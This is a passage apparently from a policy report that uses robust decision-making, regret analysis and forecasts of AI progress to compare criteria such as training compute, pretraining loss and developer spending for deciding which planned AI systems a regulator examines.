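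The team tried 16 fixed policies, and each failed badly by at least one measure in a wide range of futures. They therefore tried policies that change with events. The first kind set ten-year milestones for pollution and adjusted the effort each year to meet them. This worked better, but the computer still found futures in which it failed. The next version, Safety Valve, let decision-makers relax a milestone if meeting it cost too much, and it did well in nearly all futures. The team brought in probabilities only at this point. They worked out how likely the few futures in which Safety Valve still failed would have to be before another policy became the better choice.

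That study was a demonstration, and Lempert and colleagues say it does not support actual policy recommendations. A later project in Peru did lead to decisions. In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) used the method and two related ones to examine the investment plan of SEDAPAL, Lima's water utility. Lima has nearly ten million people and gets about 6 mm of rain a year. SEDAPAL was considering 14 projects, including reservoirs, tunnels and desalination plants, costing about $2.7 billion in total. It had projected demand from recent trends and supply from the historical climate, although both might change a great deal.

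The analysis showed that SEDAPAL did not need all the projects and could save 25% of the investment, or more than $600 million. It also showed that even the full plan would not secure enough water in every future, so Kalra and colleagues recommended looking at ways to reduce demand. Under their decision tree, SEDAPAL would start at once on projects useful in every future and build others only if river flow, demand or the feasibility of particular projects met set conditions. The savings are the team's own estimate, and it will take decades to find out whether the smaller plan supplies enough water.

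### Simulating AI systems

The same method can test criteria for AI. The options are now the criteria, and each can be scored by how many of the ten riskiest systems a regulator catches when it uses that criterion to choose 20 plans out of 100 to examine, which is all it has the staff for. The uncertain quantities include how fast training compute grows, how fast algorithms become more efficient, how much ability post-training adds, and how quickly methods spread from the leading developers to everyone else. Five values for each of these four quantities give 5⁴ = 625 futures. With 100 systems in each, that makes 62,500 imaginary systems, which an ordinary laptop can generate in seconds.

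In each future, the modeller takes four steps:

1. Draw a developer, an amount of compute, a quality of methods and an amount of post-training for each of the 100 systems, within the limits that this future allows.
2. Give each system a "true" risk, using an assumed formula.
3. Work out what each criterion would show before development, including its errors. A capability forecast, for example, is the system's capability plus a random forecasting error.
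4. Flag the top 20 systems by each criterion and count how many of the ten riskiest are among them.

How fast methods spread affects the first step, because it determines how many of the riskiest systems come from small groups, which a spending criterion misses.

A toy model small enough to solve by hand shows how much the answer can change from one future to another. Suppose that a system's capability is the sum of three contributions, from compute, algorithms and post-training, and that the three are independent. Their standard deviations across systems, or spreads, are s₁, s₂ and s₃. Suppose also, for now, that risk simply rises with capability. Compute's correlation with capability is then

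r = s₁ / √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²).

The numerator is the spread of compute and the denominator is the spread of overall capability, so compute is a good criterion only if differences in compute account for most of the differences in capability. Pretraining loss reflects both compute and algorithms. If it reflected them perfectly, its correlation with capability would be √(s₁² + s₂²) over the same denominator.

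| What mainly separates strong systems from weak ones | s₁, s₂, s₃ | Correlation of compute | Correlation of pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Algorithms | 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Post-training | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

If the contributions follow bell curves, a regulator who flags the 20 systems with the most compute catches about nine of the ten most capable in the first row and about four in the second. Choosing 20 at random would catch two.

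The search for failures should produce a condition that a regulator can monitor. Here, the formula shows that compute's correlation stays above 0.71 as long as s₁ is greater than √(s₂² + s₃²), meaning that compute varies more than the other two contributions combined. With the spreads assumed earlier for compute and methods, the condition holds across the full range of models but fails among those within a tenfold range of compute. A regulator that estimated these spreads every year could see compute becoming a less reliable criterion before it missed a dangerous system, though the regulator would need developers' confidential compute figures.

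### Choosing by regret

Once the simulation has scored every criterion in every future, someone still has to choose one. If nobody can agree on probabilities, the regulator can compare regrets. The regret of a criterion in a given future is

regret = systems caught by the best criterion in that future − systems caught by this one.

The numbers in the next table are invented. They show how many of the ten riskiest systems each of three criteria catches in three futures, with the regret in brackets.

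| Criterion | Larger training runs | Better algorithms | Unforeseen abilities | Average caught | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 9 (0) | 3 (4) | 5 (0) | 5.7 | 4 |
| Developer's spending | 7 (2) | 6 (1) | 4 (1) | 5.7 | 2 |
| Forecast capability | 8 (1) | 7 (0) | 2 (3) | 5.7 | 3 |

The three averages are equal, so a regulator who considers the futures equally likely has no reason to prefer any of the criteria. But spending does at most two systems worse than the best choice in any future, while compute can do four worse and forecasts three. Spending is therefore the cautious choice, although it is not the best in any of the futures.

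Lempert and colleagues also use relative regret, which divides the regret by the best result available in that future. Missing two systems therefore matters less if the best criterion catches nine than if it catches four. Spending is still the most cautious choice, with a largest relative regret of 22% (two out of nine). The figure is 57% for compute and 60% for forecasts, so compute now ranks ahead of forecasts.

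The rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest comes from the statistician L. J. Savage. One of its well-known faults is that it ignores everything except the worst case. Suppose the regulator thinks that better algorithms have a 60% chance and each of the other two futures 20%. Forecasts would then catch 6.2 systems on average, spending 5.8 and compute 4.6. Spending, the cautious choice, would catch 0.4 fewer systems than forecasts, which may be a reasonable sacrifice for protection against the third future.

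Adding a poor option can also change which criterion the rule picks. Suppose someone proposes a fourth criterion that catches two, ten and two systems in the three futures. Its largest regret is seven, so it is a poor choice. But it raises the best result in the second future from seven to ten, which adds three to every other criterion's regret there. The largest regret of spending is now four, while that of forecasts is still three, so forecasts become the cautious choice although neither criterion has changed. Lempert and colleagues also mention that in groups, one participant's extreme opinion can count for as much as a view everyone else shares, so people can manipulate the result by exaggerating.

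For these reasons, they use regret to look for weak points and leave the final choice to people. A regulator can also choose a criterion without knowing the exact probability of better algorithms. If the first and third futures are equally likely, compute catches the most systems on average when the chance of better algorithms is below one in three, and forecasts catch the most when it is above. The regulator only has to decide whether the chance is more likely to be above or below one in three. Experts who put it at 40% and 70% can therefore agree on forecasts.

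The environmental study suggests a further improvement: letting the choice of criterion change with events. Suppose the regulator starts with compute and switches to forecasts when it sees that algorithms have begun to matter more. If it notices halfway through the second future, it catches about five of the ten riskiest systems there, midway between the three caught using compute and the seven caught using forecasts. Across the three futures, this rule catches 9, 5 and 5. Its largest regret is two, the same as for spending, but it catches 6.3 systems on average, compared with 5.7 for spending. If the regulator notices a quarter of the way through, the largest regret falls to one.

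These scores assume that the regulator never switches by mistake, but a detector like the one Ho and colleagues simulated often raises false alarms. A mistaken switch at the start would make the regulator miss only one more system in the first future but three more in the third. The regulator could miss fewer systems by using both criteria for a while after an alarm, but it would have to examine more plans.

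### What the modeller assumes about risk

Lima's planners could calculate fairly reliably whether a set of reservoirs would meet a given demand for water at a given river flow. No one can calculate how much harm an AI system with given features would do, so the modeller has to assume a formula for it in the second step of the simulation. Because the toy model assumes that risk rises with capability, any criterion that tracks capability well is bound to score well.

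A different assumption can reverse the result. Suppose developers with more compute also protect their models much better, so that for each unit of capability compute adds, better safeguards remove two units of risk. The correlation between compute and risk in the second row of the toy model then changes from 0.30 to −0.30, and the regulator should flag the smallest training runs. Running the simulation more times cannot show which assumption is right, because every run uses the same formula. The best a modeller can do is treat the formula as another uncertainty, try several versions and report which conclusions hold in all of them.

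Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that most published attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do. They argue that a capability score should be one input to a risk model, whose output should be the likelihood and size of harm. To build such a model, a modeller first maps the steps that lead from the danger to the harm, then estimates the probability of each step. A modeller who skips the mapping ends up with numbers for whatever is easy to measure, while scenarios without probabilities can't be weighed against costs.

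Touzet and colleagues also complain that published estimates tend to overlook dependencies between events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs two difficult steps and that each succeeds 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds 1% of the time. But suppose both steps depend on whether the attacker's AI model has a certain skill. There is a 20% chance that it does, in which case each step succeeds 40% of the time, and otherwise each succeeds only 2.5% of the time. Each step still succeeds 10% of the time overall, but the whole attack now succeeds

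0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.025² ≈ 3.3%

of the time, more than three times as often as before.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of such dependencies with a probability for each link. Testers can also use it to update their estimates when they get new evidence. If a tester sees the model complete the first step, the chance that it has the skill rises from 20% to 80% (0.08 out of 0.10), and the chance that it will complete the second step rises from 10% to about 33%. Before development, a tester could use results from trial runs or the developer's previous model in the same way, with more room for error.

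Dependencies matter for the toy model too, because it treats compute and algorithms as independent. In practice, the companies with the most compute may also employ the best researchers. If the two contributions have a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between compute and capability in the second row is

(0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) / √(0.98 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63

instead of 0.30. Compute would then be a fairly useful criterion even in a future where algorithms matter most, because it would help identify the developers with good algorithms. If methods spread quickly and small groups catch up, the correlation between the two contributions falls and compute loses this advantage.

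The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" methods to model AI risk but does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. Song and colleagues call forecasting AI's effects on society very challenging. Jackson's team drew on a workshop of 22 experts to compare two current proposals. One estimates the risk of particular scenarios step by step, and the other uses Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds. The networks handle dependencies better, but large ones are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated values for all the links.

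### Events nobody has imagined

A risk model can include only the events its makers have thought of. Since a major study of reactor safety in 1975, nuclear engineers have dealt with this by working backwards from a disaster, such as a damaged reactor core, to the combinations of faults that could cause it, and forwards from each fault to its possible results. Jackson and colleagues explain that this works when engineers can identify most of the ways a machine might fail. General-purpose AI systems operate in open-ended settings, so nobody can list their possible failures as thoroughly.

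One partial remedy is to search more systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others in which assessors go through a system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from well-known attack stories. The assessors ask what harm each could lead to, alone or in combination, and also work backwards from each harm to the features that would make it possible. This is likely to reveal some dangers that nobody had written a story about, but it still relies on the assessors to see how the features could combine.

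*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that imagining disasters become a regular job. This is meant to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing that already has. The paper divides catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Its process moves events from the third group to the second.

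Carpenter and colleagues propose adapting an exercise from American terrorism insurance to AI. In the insurance exercise, the government gives insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta, and asks them to estimate their losses. For AI, one team would write a detailed account of a catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate its likelihood and the damage it would do. An agency would add these figures to the estimates for observed events, publish the result and commission the next scenario. Keeping the two groups apart makes sense, since someone who has just written a vivid story may be a poor judge of how likely it is.

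The gain from scenario modelling depends on how much a less systematic analyst would have missed. An imagined catastrophe with a 1% chance each year and a loss of $50 billion has an expected loss of $500 million a year. If an analyst who studies only past events has a one-in-five chance of including it, their estimate is too low by $400 million a year on average. Carpenter and colleagues expect the advantage to be greatest in the first rounds, because other analysts gradually learn of the same dangers.

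Stories like these could also supply new futures for testing criteria. Suppose one describes a small group that trains a cheap model on hazardous biological data, and the modeller adds a fourth future with many such systems. In that future, compute catches one of the ten riskiest systems, spending catches none, and forecasts that cover biological skills catch five. Spending was the most cautious of the three criteria across the first three futures, none of which exposed this weakness, but adding the fourth raises its largest regret from two to five and makes it the worst.

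Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Underwriters never find out what an imagined disaster would have cost, so nothing corrects their errors. Frightened underwriters may overestimate a danger and lead a regulator to ban something useful. A team that has worked through many stories may also become overconfident that few dangers remain, even though speculation cannot show how many events are still in the third group.

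Modellers can at least check whether their range of futures would have been wide enough in the past. Suppose a modeller in March 2023 had assumed that the largest training runs would grow three to five times larger each year, and that every frontier model would need a run of about that size. None of the simulated futures would have resembled 2026, when most Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A range of growth rates that started at zero would have included that possibility.

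In 2023 many experts would probably have called that lower limit implausible. Lempert and colleagues would still have kept it, because they consider it less harmful to include a few impossible futures than to leave out one that matters. Analysts can later examine a suspicious future and remove it if a conclusion depends on it, but they can't examine a future they never included.

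## Which criteria hold up under which course of AI progress

Nobody has yet run such a test on the criteria for judging planned AI systems. The closest published study forecasts how many models will exceed various compute thresholds by 2028. A regulator could use it to predict how many models a threshold would flag, but not whether they would be the dangerous ones. Claims about how well each criterion would rank systems in a given future therefore still rest mostly on argument.

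### Four possible futures

Published work describes at least four possible courses for AI progress, and several could happen at once. In the first, developers keep making their training runs larger. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect this and project that the compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year until 2028. Anthropic's Mythos is some of the best recent evidence for this course. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, infers from its fivefold higher price that it is about five times larger. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Anthropic trained it with around 10²⁷ FLOP. He based this on the company's total compute, but McCandlish has since said that outsiders generally overestimate how much Anthropic uses for training. If AI progress follows this course, the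 strongest models will also be those with the largest training runs, and runs of 10²⁷ FLOP will become common.

In the second future, better algorithms drive progress. IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks much of the recent improvement came from them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted scores left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. The sign of this future is that capability scores keep rising while the largest training runs barely grow.

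In the third future, strong abilities spread rapidly to cheap or open models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) says this could happen if Chinese companies distil American models, or steal the models and the algorithms behind them. The evidence is thinnest for this future. O'Brien and colleagues put open models six to twelve months behind closed ones in 2025, and MIRI estimated a very fast fall in the compute needed to catch up. Both findings suggest that followers catch up quickly, but neither shows that the gap is closing. A regulator could track how long it takes the first open model to match each new ability of a closed one, and how much compute that model used.

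In the fourth future, AI does most AI research. Evidence for this future has grown the most in recent months. METR found in November that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted.

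The estimate depends on METR's choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report arguing that some research steps cannot run in parallel, which could delay runaway progress even after AI takes over the work.

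Anthropic's own marker for this future is the point at which AI helps it make two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that they posed little catastrophic risk.

The second and fourth futures look alike from outside because capability grows faster than compute in both. Telling them apart requires finding out whether people or AI made the discoveries. For Mythos, *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes an account, based on interviews with the people involved, that AI gave them no significant help.

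### How the criteria fare in each future

If training runs keep growing and methods change slowly, nearly every criterion works. The developers with the most money train the largest models, those models reach the lowest loss, and small trial runs predict their abilities fairly well. The criteria mostly pick out the same models, so a regulator gains little from using several. The exception is a small specialised model, which a regulator could identify only from its planned training data.

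If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, training compute is a poor way to rank the leading models, loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and forecasts require new trial runs. Spending is still a partly useful criterion because developers need a lot of compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, though a small group may find a better method first.

When a strong model spreads rapidly, forecasts of general capability barely distinguish between the systems built on it. Suppose 60 of 100 planned systems start from the same strong open model, and all ten dangerous systems are among those 60. The forecast gives the 60 nearly the same score, so a regulator who can examine only 20 has to choose among them almost at random and catches, on average, about 10 × 20/60 ≈ 3.3 of the dangerous ones. Compute and spending do no better, because each developer adds only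 a little training. The regulator can tell the plans apart by the data each group adds, the tools it connects and the people it serves, but only if it knows about the plans, and a group that means harm will not file one.

When AI does the research, the developer's research capacity becomes the most useful early criterion, since the strongest systems will probably come from the companies with the most AI researchers and the chips to run their experiments. However, this criterion cannot rank models from the same company. The regulator also has less time. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A developer that tests its models every six months, the longest interval METR's template allows, could train several generations between tests.

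In the table, "measured" means that researchers or companies have data from real models on how the criterion relates to loss or capability. Nobody has measured any of these criteria against actual harm.

| Criterion | Larger runs | Better algorithms | Rapid spread | AI-run research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Works (measured) | Fails among leading models (measured) | Fails (argued) | Fails among leading models (argued) |
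| Pretraining loss | Works (measured on few models) | Works for pretraining, fails for reinforcement learning (measured) | Weakened (argued) | Partly works, with little notice (argued) |
| Forecast capability | Works for average scores (measured) | Needs new trial runs (argued) | Many ties (argued) | Past trends fall behind (measured at Anthropic) |
| Developer's spending and research | Works (argued) | Partly works (argued) | Fails (argued) | Works for companies, not single models (argued) |
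| Planned data, design and use | Works for specialised risks (argued) | Works for specialised risks (argued) | Works if disclosed (measured for data in small models) | Weakened, as plans change quickly (argued) |

No criterion works in all four futures. Spending fails mainly when abilities spread to small groups, which is when planned data matters most.

### How many models would exceed a threshold

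Kumar and Manning's forecast covers the first future in detail. They used Epoch AI's database of notable models, which has compute estimates for about 450 of them, and fitted their trends to 296 models from 2017 to 2023. The forecast has four steps:

1. Project the total compute used for AI. Kumar and Manning gave an estimate of 3.4-fold growth a year three times the weight of one of 6.3-fold, which comes to (3 × 3.4 + 6.3)/4 ≈ 4.1.
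2. Assign 40% of it to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, customers and other uses.
3. Assume that the year's largest run takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute.
4. Divide the training compute among models by size. In the middle case, models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90%, the next factor of ten gets about 9%, and so on. Draw models at random until they use up each group's share.

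They ran this 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range that held 90% of the results. The first two result columns count all models released so far, while the last counts only new ones.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models within tenfold of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
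| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The relative count stays level because the models grow in proportion to total compute. In the middle case, the largest run uses about 16% of the year's training compute. If the sizes of the models in the top group are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average model is 39% as large as the largest, so it uses about 6.2% of the total. The whole group uses 90%, enough for about 15 models (90/6.2). If total compute quadruples, each model is four times as large and the group still has about 15 models.

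The next group down gets a tenth as much compute for models a tenth as large, so it also contains about 15. A fixed threshold therefore catches about 15 new models a year for every factor of ten between it and the largest run. When the largest run grows 4.1-fold, that gap widens by log₁₀ 4.1 ≈ 0.61 factors of ten, which adds about nine models to the yearly count. Kumar and Manning's medians fit this well, with 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

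The relative threshold is much easier to manage for a regulator that can examine 20 systems a year. However, the number of models a law would cover could be lower than these figures, because developers may sell some models only in other countries, or higher, because companies that modify an existing model may add to the total.

Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. But they had already used those years to fit the trends, so this is weak evidence of how well the method predicts. For 2024, the method gave 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the 24 Epoch AI had found, but Kumar and Manning had set that year's largest run to match the database.

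Kumar and Manning's assumption about compute growth looks about right so far, at least for Anthropic, whose compute bill rose 3.8-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. But the share of compute they assumed goes into released models looks much too high. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. If 40% of that had gone into training models for release, it would have paid for about 50 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at Heim and Koessler's 2024 price. Most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. A few much larger runs could make up some of the difference, but the company evidently spends a great deal on experiments, internal use and models it does not release. If other developers do the same, fewer models will exceed the thresholds than Kumar and Manning forecast. Checking this properly would require compute figures that developers keep secret.

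A relative threshold can keep the number of covered models steady and still miss some that it should cover. If Greenblatt is right that Mythos used about 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would be 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of the year's other Claude models would fall below it, probably including some that advanced the frontier.

### A model of AI-run research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, modelled the fourth future in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, capability depends on effective compute, which combines training compute with software efficiency, and AI research goes through three stages. First, AI automates programming, which lets a company run experiments faster. Then it matches the best people at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it does all the research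 and improves itself.

In the model, compute both trains each new system and runs the experiments that lead to better software, so a shortage of chips can slow research even if AI does all the programming. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. Some simulations go from full automation to superintelligence in months, while others slow down until more compute is available. Software accounts for more than half of the progress in most simulations.

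A simpler version in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shows how much the dates depend on uncertain inputs. It assumes that the extra productivity AI gives programmers doubles at a steady rate until AI can replace them. Kokotajlo's estimates in August were that AI made programmers twice as productive, that the gain doubled every five months and that full automation meant 20 times. The gain has to rise from 1 to 19, so

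time = 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. A METR study had found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as productive, though METR thought this too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of two, the same calculation takes 33 months.

Forecasts from the full model have also moved a lot. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median forecast for when coding will be automated moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August, his median was November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070.

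METR's findings at Anthropic then surprised all of them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

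For a compute threshold fixed today, this would mean losing value much faster than it has so far. Ho and colleagues' figures put a normal year's progress at 0.53 units of capability, 0.23 from fourfold growth in compute and 0.30 from better methods. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast, METR's central estimate for Anthropic's scores, the total is about 1.01. METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the change, so methods must now add about 0.78. Ten times the compute is worth 0.39 units, so the time for better methods to do the work of a tenfold larger run falls from

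0.39/0.30 = 1.3 years to 0.39/0.78 = 0.5 years.

With the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found across all developers, it would take about nine months. Either way, a threshold could become more than ten times looser between annual reviews like those by California's Department of Technology.

Over a longer period the loss could be enormous. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a model with eight parameters, and in most of its simulations AI becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times more efficient by 2035. If all of that gain applied to training, abilities that now take 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take between 10¹⁹ and 10²³ FLOP. One Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed could perform 10¹⁹ FLOP in about nine hours. Small training runs may gain less than large ones, as Ho warns, but no fixed compute threshold would be useful across that range.

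In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed minimum shares for how companies spend their compute, rather than a fixed compute threshold. For example, a company would have to spend at least 70% on serving outside users and at least 25% on safety work that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Officials would adjust these minimums according to a capability index, so the criterion would respond even to better algorithms that nobody had predicted, but only after the index had risen.

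### How wide the range of futures should be

Modellers can use the record of AI forecasts to judge how wide a range of progress to consider. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

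| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
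| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Faster progress in general would produce all five mistakes, so they are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster pace would last, and that he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet greatly affect economic output or employment.

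Other forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found the median forecast nearly exact for FrontierMath, at 40% against an actual 40.7%, and fairly close on most other tests. The largest error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench tests hacking skill, which matters more to a regulator worried about severe risk than the skills the other tests measure.

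Outsiders overestimated how much compute Anthropic's training runs used, so making every trend faster would be wrong for compute. The range should therefore include cases where trends that used to move together diverge, such as a model that is stronger than expected even though its training run was smaller than expected.

An assessment of the criteria should also include futures that experts consider unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance to a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. A modeller who relied on the superforecasters and dropped every future with a chance below 10% would have left it out. A year later, METR thought that progress at Anthropic might already have accelerated by as much as threefold, although it measured progress differently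 this time.

A regulator needs enough simulations of unlikely futures to test criteria against them. After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated histories that matched its estimate. If a regulator had run 1,000 futures from their August model and kept only the matching ones, fewer than 40 would have remained, too few to show reliably how each criterion performs when other conditions also vary. The regulator can fix this by simulating extreme futures more often than their probability warrants and giving each one less weight when calculating averages.
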